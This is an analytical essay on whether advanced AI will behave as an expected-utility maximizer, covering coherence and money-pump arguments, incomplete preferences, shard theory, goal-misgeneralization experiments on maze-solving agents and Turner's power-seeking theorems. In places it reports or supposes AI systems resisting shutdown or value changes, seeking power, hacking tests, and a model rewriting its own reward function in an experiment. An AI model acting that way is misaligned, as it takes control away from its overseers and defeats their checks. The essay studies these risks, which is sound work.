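The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no coherence theorems, because none of the results that alignment writers cite shows that every agent except an expected-utility maximizer is liable to avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that people whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but this constrains only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids needless losses only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

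An agent that has to choose between two things will always choose something, even if its preferences are incomplete. It may lack a preference for two reasons. Someone who doesn't care which of two $10 bundles they get is indifferent, and adding a dollar to one bundle settles the choice. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't decide between them may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it doesn't maximize expected utility.

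An agent with preferential gaps seems vulnerable to a money pump. The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−) but can't rank the album (B) against either. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers A− for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again, which leaves it with the egg and a dollar less than it started with.

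The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. This rule never forces it to act against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that an agent following this rule is immune to every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

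The most obvious weakness in this defence is that real agents rarely know what they will be offered. Thornley replies that an agent that loses out because it couldn't foresee an offer lacked information, and that its preferences needn't be at fault. This seems right, since an agent with complete preferences can also regret a trade after an unexpected offer, but it doesn't settle whether incomplete preferences would make such losses more common.

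Without completeness, the support for the other three axioms weakens too. The most careful money pumps are in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who assumes completeness when defending those axioms. The $3 pump still works on any agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But the transitivity axiom rules out more than such cycles, because it also covers weak preferences, where the agent likes one thing at least as much as another.

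Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had criticized coherence arguments in 2018, thought Thornley's headline was misleading. Shah argued that every theorem has assumptions, and that people who describe one in English can't list them all. Shah offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley said didn't exist: if an agent can name a price for every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah agreed that completeness was a doubtful assumption. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the field had made a serious error or only left out a detail.

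### Would such an agent fill in its gaps?

A more ambitious defence is that an agent can have gaps but would benefit from closing them. John Wentworth argued in 2019 that there was nothing wrong with gaps, but changed his mind after a discussion with Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell explain why. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade.

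They use themselves as the committee, sharing a pizza. Wentworth gives pepperoni 3 points, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. Lorell gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and somebody offers to swap it for anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. On the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. They could instead sign a contract in which both give up these vetoes:

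| | What they eat | Wentworth's average | Lorell's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| With the contract | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, a change both of them wanted. The contract also completes the pair's preferences, because together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

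A plain contract doesn't always work. If offers of pepperoni were three times as common as offers of anchovy, Lorell would lose more anchovy than he gained, and his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If Lorell gives up his veto with probability one third, the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. Wentworth's average then rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and Lorell's from 2.5 to 2.75.

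The method works whenever an agent ranks two options against each other but ranks neither against a third. Here, the two are the egg and the egg minus a dollar, and the third is the album. Wentworth and Lorell call this strong incompleteness. They also argue that an agent without strong incompleteness already behaves like a utility maximizer, because one can treat any options it leaves unranked as tied. If so, the only stable agents are utility maximizers.

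Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with their argument. The committee members must agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no contract that both will sign. They may also need to revise the contract as they learn more. The members are also inconsistent, because they plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could still arise if a designer, evolution or a training process set the agent's preferences in advance.

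Thornley's main objection was this inconsistency. Suppose the pair have mushroom, and will get an offer of pepperoni only if they first accept anchovy. An agent that looks ahead can accept both swaps and end up with pepperoni, without ranking anchovy against anything. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't notice, so it has no reason to change its preferences. On Thornley's view, the argument shows only that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

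Even the designer doesn't always gain from completing an agent's preferences. Suppose that half the time, an agent that picks the album can later swap it for the egg plus a dollar, and the other half of the time, an agent that picks the egg can later swap it for the album plus a dollar. A short-sighted agent that picks the egg with probability p misses the better prize with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so making it always prefer the egg wouldn't help. Completing its preferences would help only if the designer expected one kind of offer more often than the other.

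The most thorough formal defence of incomplete preferences is Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen requires that nobody can force an agent into a loss, and that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still available at each choice, and follows any of them that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proved that agents that follow this rule and reason backwards from later choices meet this standard, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

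This result answers the charge that gaps must leave an agent worse off, but the rule might still remove the gaps in another way. Every time the agent turns something down, it restricts what it may choose later. After enough choices, it might behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could have picked either when it set off. Some trammelling can occur when the agent discovers new options along the way, but Petersen proved a limit on it in settings without chance events. Suppose the options are the egg or the album, each with $0, $1 or $2 added, and the agent can't rank any egg option against any album option. However many choices it faces, its choice between the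 egg with $2 and the album with $2 will remain arbitrary.

One critic of Petersen's work objected that this only moves the completion to the start, since the agent picks a plan at random and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. The objection matters because Thornley wants to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safe. Thornley hopes that an AI with no preference between having its shutdown button pressed and not pressed would leave the button alone. The critic imagined an AI that, when its developers turned it on, chose between making sure that somebody pressed the button and making sure that nobody did. Whichever plan it picked, it would then resist any attempt to change the outcome.

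The dispute about gaps in an agent's preferences matters less to the maximizer model than the effort spent on it might suggest. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, the statistician Robert Nau showed that if one drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences instead of a single one. The agent then prefers one option to another only when every utility in the set ranks it higher. For example, a machine that can't rank paperclips against staples but wants more of both will still prefer to acquire steel, because steel is useful for making either and so acquiring it scores higher on every utility function in the set. An agent with gaps may therefore be nearly as dangerous as a maximizer, unless somebody has put the gaps where they affect its reasons to gather power or avoid shutdown.

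### What the preferences are about

Shah's objection from 2018 threatens the model more seriously. Suppose an AI satisfies every axiom. Shah argues that this alone doesn't tell us anything about what it will do, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

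A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function gives the highest score at every step for doing what its program does. To ensure that the function describes the robot correctly, the score can also stay at zero forever after any departure from the program. The robot isn't pursuing anything, and nobody can take money from it by exploiting its preferences. By contrast, a machine whose goal was to twitch as much as possible might seize resources to protect its motors.

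The victim of the $3 money pump is coherent by the same standard. Perhaps it wanted C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and was willing to pay for the variety. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

The coherence argument therefore faces a dilemma. If an agent may have preferences about whole histories, including its own actions, then no behaviour violates the axioms, and the conclusion that advanced AI will be coherent predicts nothing. If the agent has preferences only about how the world ends up, then returning to where it started is a waste, and coherence rules out a great deal, but the axioms don't support the assumption that an AI's preferences are limited in this way.

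Shah also argues that it would be surprising if the mathematics alone implied danger. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Most people who fear advanced AI would presumably fear it in that world too, so their fear must depend on something besides how the AI handles probabilities. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but argues that anyone who expects this should defend it as a prediction about what people will build.

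Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Others have made the connection explicit by adding the premise that the agent cares about future states of the world. The better such an agent gets at serving its preferences, the more it will behave like the paperclip maximizer. Shah accepts this version, but it doesn't explain why an AI would care about future states.

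Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on outcomes will make it care about outcomes, a claim that depends on evidence about how trained systems behave. Another possible argument is that AIs with other preferences would lose to AIs that care about outcomes. One participant in the debate imagined teenagers playing a stock-market game who don't care about making money and only want the prices to show amusing numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took, so coherence wouldn't emerge from their preferences. Another participant replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded for profit. Competition can therefore favour agents that care about outcomes, but only if such agents are already competing and the rules let them take over.

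An AI that also cares about its own actions wouldn't necessarily be useless or easy to beat. Consider a trading program that earns a point for making the same trade as a pure profit maximizer if that trade is legal, and for not trading if it is illegal. This program is coherent, and it makes nearly as much money as the maximizer if most profitable trades are legal. But it is difficult to train, because developers can measure profit every day, while courts may take years to decide that a trade was illegal. Such an AI might therefore be more expensive to build.

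### How strong is the pressure toward coherence?

Katja Grace argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah's objection is about logical possibility, whereas predictions about AI depend on probability. The process of becoming coherent could make some behaviour more common, even though coherence doesn't exclude any behaviour. The mathematics might therefore give some reason to expect that advanced AI will be a maximizer, even if it can't guarantee it.

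Grace's second point is that an agent can look coherent from the outside without being coherent inside. Two parked cars each contain a couple. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. One utility function could describe both cars, since neither is moving, but only the second couple has a reason to change. Similarly, an AI's actions might fit some elaborate utility function even though the preferences that produce them conflict.

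Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for somebody. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user is paying $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that justified the higher price. One can invent a preference that makes these choices sensible, such as liking to agree with salespeople. But if the assistant actually cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to fix the inconsistency. So do its developers, since customers might switch to a competitor's assistant that doesn't waste their money.

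Grace expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about 12, rather than start wanting an exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will then waste less and be more effective at getting what it already wanted, much as a company does better with one chief executive than with three who keep reversing each other's decisions. An agent that trades 15 blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and 10 on other days has consistent preferences, so it faces no internal pressure to change, though its owner might object to the Tuesday rate.

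AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before this pressure changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth dealing with. The agent must respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because every exchange was a good one. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still give inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

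Shah largely agreed with Grace. Both thought coherence arguments can explain how an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to have stronger and more consistent ones, but not how an intelligent system would acquire goals in the first place. Shah doubted that GPT-3 cared about anything, and thought an extremely capable expert system might not either.

Another critic doubted that anyone knows what it means for a real system to have the inner preferences that Grace describes. The critic compared utility to a computer game character's health points. One could prove theorems about health points, which are obviously related to health, but a surgeon who tried to design the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about how livers work. Someone replied that a theorem showing how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would still be a great advance.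 Both can be right, since expected utility might describe an agent's choices well even if it is a poor guide to the mechanism that produces them.

Adam Bales examines whether sophisticated AI would avoid exploitation. He observes that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and would pay just as much to avoid a 1% or 0.001% chance. This looks strange, but each payment reduces the risk, so the agent isn't certain to lose anything of value. An AI that considered infinite suffering infinitely bad would behave like this, and it isn't obvious that anyone could exploit it. Bales suggests that one could drop continuity or keep it as a convenient simplification. He is more willing than Thornley to accept money pumps for the other axioms.

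He then argues that being open to exploitation often does little harm. Many companies make decisions by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three projects Z, X, Y, a second ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. Two directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences. Companies still use boards despite fierce competition. A money pump can hurt them only if somebody knows their preferences, has the right things to trade and wants to exploit them. In practice, people who take advantage of others mostly rely on better information, lies or threats, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect anyone against those.

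Becoming coherent also takes computation and effort. Exact expected-utility maximization requires more computation than any machine could perform, unless the machine uses a very crude description of the world. And developers could put the same effort into making the AI better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Bales thinks intelligence may make coherence harder to achieve, because an intelligent agent notices more distinctions and has preferences about more of them, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. In some experiments, many animals came closer to satisfying the axioms than humans did.

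One of these drawbacks undermines Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving AI would repair its own preferences. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse. The original AI therefore has a reason not to make the repair. It also has a reason to make it, because the cycle could cost it money, and the axioms don't determine which reason is stronger.

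Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands but supports a weaker claim. He argues that the risk of exploitation will probably make advanced AI resemble an expected-utility maximizer more closely than it otherwise would, especially in situations that it often encounters or where somebody is likely to exploit it. He recommends using several models of advanced AI side by side. His conclusion is much weaker than what early writers claimed. It also means that a question theory seemed to have settled is now an empirical one, because researchers can measure how coherent AI systems are and whether they become more coherent as they improve.

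### Where taste can enter

Nobody in this debate disputes von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, and its validity doesn't depend on who reads it. But temperament could still influence which axioms people find obvious, what they think an AI's preferences are about, and how much they are willing to conclude beyond what a theorem proves.

Philosophers and economists have disagreed about the axioms for decades. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a psychology commentary, calls completeness "normatively dubious", meaning it is doubtful that rationality requires it. The economist Robert Aumann published a utility theory without completeness in 1962, 45 years before Omohundro's paper on self-improving AI, so the alternative was already available. But utility theory is less tidy without completeness, and people who like a single formula might be reluctant to give completeness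 up.

Philosophers also disagree about which rules should replace it. Suppose a coin flip decides what is in two boxes. The first contains the egg if the coin lands heads and the album if it lands tails. The second contains the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The second box seems better, since it offers the same chances of the same prizes with a dollar added. Yet however the coin lands, you will be comparing an egg with an album, which you can't rank, so taking the first also seems reasonable. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that you must take the second box, against philosophers who think you may take either.

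The standard theory that alignment writers took from economics includes completeness, so they didn't need an unusual temperament to overlook it. Their repeating the mistake for more than a decade, by Thornley's account, needs more explanation. A field that attracted people who already found the conclusion natural might well have failed to check it. But by 2019 three people working on AI safety, Shah, Drexler and Ngo, had questioned the step from coherence to goals. Thornley and Petersen defend gaps in preferences with the same formal decision theory that others use to argue against such gaps, and Wentworth has argued for both sides, so a liking for this kind of mathematics evidently doesn't determine which conclusion a person reaches.

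Deciding what an AI's preferences are about leaves more room for taste. The examples in these arguments mostly involve goods such as fruit, pizza and money, where it is natural to assume that only the final result matters. Someone who thinks good conduct means keeping promises and following rules, rather than acting for distant consequences, may find it just as natural that an AI could care about its own actions. Both kinds of AI can satisfy all four axioms, so the mathematics can't be used to decide which assumption is right.

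Yudkowsky openly relies on more than the theorems. He has described them as many spotlights illuminating the same structure from different directions, and has said that no rival to expected utility has comparable support. He has also said that to understand utility as he does, people would have to work through exercises that he doesn't know how to prescribe, such as finding ways to pump money out of dozens of agents. He mentioned having a particular talent in this area. Through practice, mathematicians do often acquire sound intuitions that they can't fully put into words. But outsiders can't check such an intuition the way they can check a proof, and people who find the exercises rewarding are more likely to finish them.

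## Experiments on small trained agents: the case from shard theory

Yudkowsky expects an AI trained on outcomes to care about outcomes. Shard theory gives a different account of what training does, and researchers have tested parts of it on small agents that play video games.

### From reward to shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022, starting from how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of somebody who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in their brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily in similar situations, and in time they form a friendship shard, which mostly influences decisions when friends are involved.

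People acquire many shards this way. When several are active at once, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and behaviour is the combined result. Turner gives the example of someone about to see their mother. To predict what they'll do, he would ask how the last visit went and whether the person is shy or tired, rather than which action best serves a fixed life goal.

A small artificial example shows the mechanism. Suppose an agent in a maze comes to a fork and can go left or right. One signal shows which way the cheese lies and another shows which way the top-right corner lies. Each is +1 for right and −1 for left, and each has an adjustable weight:

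score for going right = (cheese weight × cheese signal) + (corner weight × corner signal)

probability of going right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Both weights start at 0, so the agent goes right half the time. In the first maze the cheese is in the top-right corner, and both signals are +1. The agent happens to go right, finds the cheese and earns a reward of 10. A standard training rule then changes each weight by:

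step size × reward × (1 − probability of the choice made) × signal

With a step size of 0.1, this comes to 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for each weight. The next time the agent faces the same fork, its score is 1 and it goes right 73% of the time.

Training has strengthened the pull of the corner as much as the pull of the cheese, because both were in the same direction when the agent was rewarded. Now the cheese is on the left and the corner is still on the right. If being near the cheese doubles its signal, the score is −0.5 and the agent goes to the cheese 62% of the time. If being far from the cheese halves its signal, the score is 0.25 and the agent goes toward the corner 56% of the time. Shard theorists expect the influences on real agents to depend on context in this way.

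The reward of 10 was only a multiplier in the training rule. The agent never observed it, and nothing inside the agent represents it. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, made this the central point of his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer would press a button in the maze that registered a reward of 10 without any cheese, but an agent whose training had strengthened only influences toward cheese and corners would have no reason to press it.

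If Turner is right, it isn't true by definition that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. But this doesn't refute the maximizer model, because an agent could learn to maximize something other than reward. For example, it might care only about cheese and be willing to tear down the maze to get more of it.

The point about reward is disputed. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen argued that reward *is* the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's essay is mainly about methods that directly strengthen or weaken an agent's tendencies. Other agents, such as AIXI, predict how much reward each plan would bring and pick the best one. Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward, but doubts that it resembles anything people will build with reinforcement learning.

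### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The main experiments came before shard theory. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues altered simple video games so that the reward always came with something else, then separated the two. In one game, a neural network steered a mouse through mazes with cheese in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In another, the agent had to dodge enemies to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. A third agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

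These agents were still good at finding their way and avoiding enemies. Langosco and colleagues used a small grid to tell a competent agent with the wrong goal from one that had simply broken down. They compared two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for a particular square, or it was following a fixed program without a goal. When the path led to where the goal used to be, the first explanation had a probability above 99.9%. When the agent had memorized its moves and got lost, that probability was only about 7%. Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function applies less here, because the test allows only goals of the form "reach this square". Training can therefore produce behaviour that is goal-directed in a meaningful sense, which is evidence for the maximizer model.

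Other results fit the goal-maximizer model badly. In one maze, an agent earned a reward for each locked chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. A maximizer gathers resources because they serve its goal, so it would have stopped once it had enough keys. This agent seems to have learned to collect keys for their own sake. An AI could hoard resources for the same reason, without having worked out that they are useful.

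The coin game produced a different mismatch, between the actor, which chose the agent's moves, and the critic, which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The same reward had taught the two parts different things, but the critic matters only during training, so this wasn't a conflict over what the finished agent should do.

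More varied training largely fixed the problem. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went for a coin wherever it was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied another remedy in the cheese maze: judging an agent by the situation where it falls furthest short of the best possible score.

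Defenders of the maximizer model can reasonably say that the mouse's tendency to head for corners comes from narrow training, and that AI trained on millions of different tasks will have more unified goals. But in these games, varied training unified the agent's behaviour around the goal its developers intended.

### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, analyzed one of Langosco's maze agents to find out whether such an agent has one goal or several. This agent had trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The team ran it through thousands of new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split.

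The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, making over a third fewer errors. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The goal the agent pursued therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

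A maximizer that valued both the cheese and the corner, and preferred to arrive sooner, would also go for the cheese when it was close, but it would measure closeness in steps. Straight-line distance still predicted the agent's choices after the team controlled for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than cheese that was equally far to walk but further away on the screen. A shard that responds to the sight of nearby cheese would produce this behavior. One could write a utility function that rewards approaching cheese that looks close, but there would have been little reason to propose it before watching the agent.

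The team also looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these 11 with the same channels from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. Raising a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

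They then recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, and subtracted that difference while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there. The two changes also worked together, as one would expect if the network handled the cheese and the corner separately.

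This internal evidence doesn't settle how many goals the agent had. A pure cheese maximizer would also need to represent where the cheese is, and anyone who falsified that information could redirect the agent. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the researchers may have changed what the agent perceived rather than its goals. The case for several goals rests mainly on how the agent behaved at the forks. Turner has since written in notes on his essays that his team's work is strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. That is a lot to conclude from one game, although the results were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks.

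### Larger agents

The maze network had 3.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 had 50,000 times as many. Turner himself finds shard theory a less natural fit for chatbots, because it is hard to say what the shards of a model such as Google's Gemini would be.

The tests Turner cites on larger models are about reward. In a follow-up to the reward essay, he points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, toward rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A model that cared mainly about reward would presumably have done it much more often, but Claude may have held back for other reasons, such as having learned that tampering is wrong. Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably test why a model took a particular action.

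Models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner says the 2022 essay was never about this, because such a model's goal may be to pass the tests, not to increase the reward signal itself. He says a system would prove him wrong if, after ordinary reinforcement learning, it tried to influence its own reward signal and chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

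Even if he wins that bet, it won't show that large models have many context-dependent goals, because a model with one stable goal other than reward would pass the same test.

### Could shards merge into a maximizer?

Richard Ngo thinks shard theorists have neglected the most important question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of them. Ngo complained that shard theory is hardly a theory, since many machine-learning researchers already assume that neural networks are sets of rules of thumb. Ngo finds more use in the idea that simple influences can combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more consistently. People who start out caring about whoever is in front of them sometimes become utilitarians, who try to maximize everyone's welfare and will reorganize their lives around it. If an AI reflected on its values in the same way, a bundle of shards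 might be only an early stage of a maximizer.

Another critic objected that shard theory begins with shards as simple as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another, without explaining how one becomes the other. The critic said that alignment researchers had always expected AI to start as a crude set of rules and end as a rational agent, and that shard theory leaves the same change unexplained inside the agent's head.

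Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He and Pope had described the beginning of the process with the example of a baby who likes both juice and a friendly adult. A baby who keeps turning from one to the other gets neither, so learning should favour a planner that settles on one plan while each shard bids for the plans it prefers. Turner said he had ideas about the later stages but burned out before publishing them.

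Shard theorists have a partial answer in the essay on reward. Suppose an AI has learned to care about putting trash away, and it understands that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button instead. It would then put away less trash, so its present values give it a reason not to press. By the same reasoning, an AI with several shards should resist any reflection that would eliminate one of them. But this answer relies on instrumental convergence, because it assumes that agents with all sorts of values will protect them. Pope remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from changing its values, so an AI made of shards could still resist its developers.

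The disagreement matters because Turner thinks imperfect shards may be good enough. If an AI cares somewhat about human welfare, then human welfare will carry some weight in its decisions. Whether that protects anyone depends on how the shards combine. Suppose an AI divides its resources between human welfare, with a weight of 0.3, and paperclips, with a weight of 0.7. If each unit of resources always adds the same amount of value, it will spend everything on paperclips, because they have the higher weight. If returns diminish, so that value grows with the logarithm of the resources, it will spend 30% on human welfare. The AI is a maximizer in both cases, but people might be able to live alongside it only in the second. The maze experiments can't show which case is more likely, because the trained mouse doesn't reflect on its values.

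### Turner's change of mind

Turner had earlier produced some of the best-known mathematics supporting the maximizer model. In early 2018 he decided that somebody had to solve the alignment problem. He remembered little formal mathematics and worked through the textbooks on MIRI's reading list. The following year he set out to prove instrumental convergence.

A toy version shows how Turner's proof works. A robot can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one final state, or it can keep running and later choose among three others. If each of the four final states gets a random reward, each is equally likely to have the highest, so keeping running is the best choice in three cases out of four. Swapping the shutdown reward with any of the other three turns a set of rewards that makes shutdown best into one that makes running best. Turner defined power as an agent's average ability to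 earn reward across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 0.5 from shutdown and 0.75 from the best of the other three states, so it has more power if it keeps running.

The resulting paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. The proof covered only agents that act optimally and can observe everything. Turner and Tadepalli then extended the result to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making, provided the agent can be redirected toward different goals. The philosopher David Thorstad has since raised five challenges to such theorems. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* also examines the theorems' role in arguments for existential risk.

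Turner's thesis contained 281 theorems. By October 2024 he had found no mistake in the 2021 paper's proofs, but he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper in case it misled people about what real training produces. His main reason was that the proofs treat the reward function as the agent's goal, a view he no longer held. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had lost thousands of hours to this confusion.

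Turner also stopped assuming that optimal behaviour is a good guide to trained behaviour. Ngo had argued against this assumption while Turner was developing the theorems, saying that an optimal agent for anything like the real world would need infinite computation. Turner disagreed at the time and later called his failure to listen a serious error.

A third reason is that the theorems are about how many reward functions favour power, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of addition examples give wrong answers to new sums, yet networks trained on such examples do learn to add. Turner, who had written two papers of counting arguments, joked that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He had also expected advanced AI to come from robots and competitive games, and he thinks language models turned out gentler.

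Turner's history only partly fits the self-selection hypothesis. He learned the subject from MIRI's reading list and enjoyed abstract mathematics, so he was the sort of person who, according to the hypothesis, would accept the model, and he did. But he traces his central mistake to mainstream computer science, where textbooks and other authorities routinely describe reinforcement learning as training agents to maximize reward. He suspects that the phrase descends from engineers in the 1950s who talked about minimizing cost, and that Bostrom simply repeated it. If he is right, misleading terminology explains some of what critics attribute to temperament.

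Dissent from someone so inclined to agree is fairly strong evidence. But Turner credits conversations with Pope for the insight about reward, so an outsider shouldn't treat their views as independent evidence. Turner's later career also shows that a dissenter can leave a forum's debates and still stay in the field. At the end of 2022 he turned to experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and he now works at Google DeepMind.

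Turner also rejects less than the title of the 2024 essay suggests. He was arguing against the idea that language models with light additional training will develop hidden goals on their own. A commenter asked about training AI for a very long time on rich tasks, with rewards for outcomes, until it learned to pursue goals in all kinds of circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Developers now use reinforcement learning on outcomes to train coding models, so this exception may cover much of what people fear.

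### Are shard theorists projecting too?

Shard theorists could also be accused of projection, because they explicitly model AI on people. An AXRP podcast interview with Pope (2023) described shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Turner also uses examples from human life, about pizza, friends and mothers.

Shard theorists can answer that they have specified what the two kinds of mind share. Turner argues that brains and language models both start out partly random, learn from prediction and reward, and change through many local adjustments. He thinks this comparison is better than the popular one between AI training and evolution, but that experiments on language models are more relevant than either. His team also used the comparison to form an expectation that the maze network would have several context-dependent goals, which their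 experiments could have disproved.

However, the analogy depends on how well shard theory describes humans. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context resembled conditioning, in which people and animals learn to respond to particular cues. But it left out top-down influences in the brain, which may make people's values less tied to the situations in which they learned them. If so, even human values may be more unified than shard theory implies.

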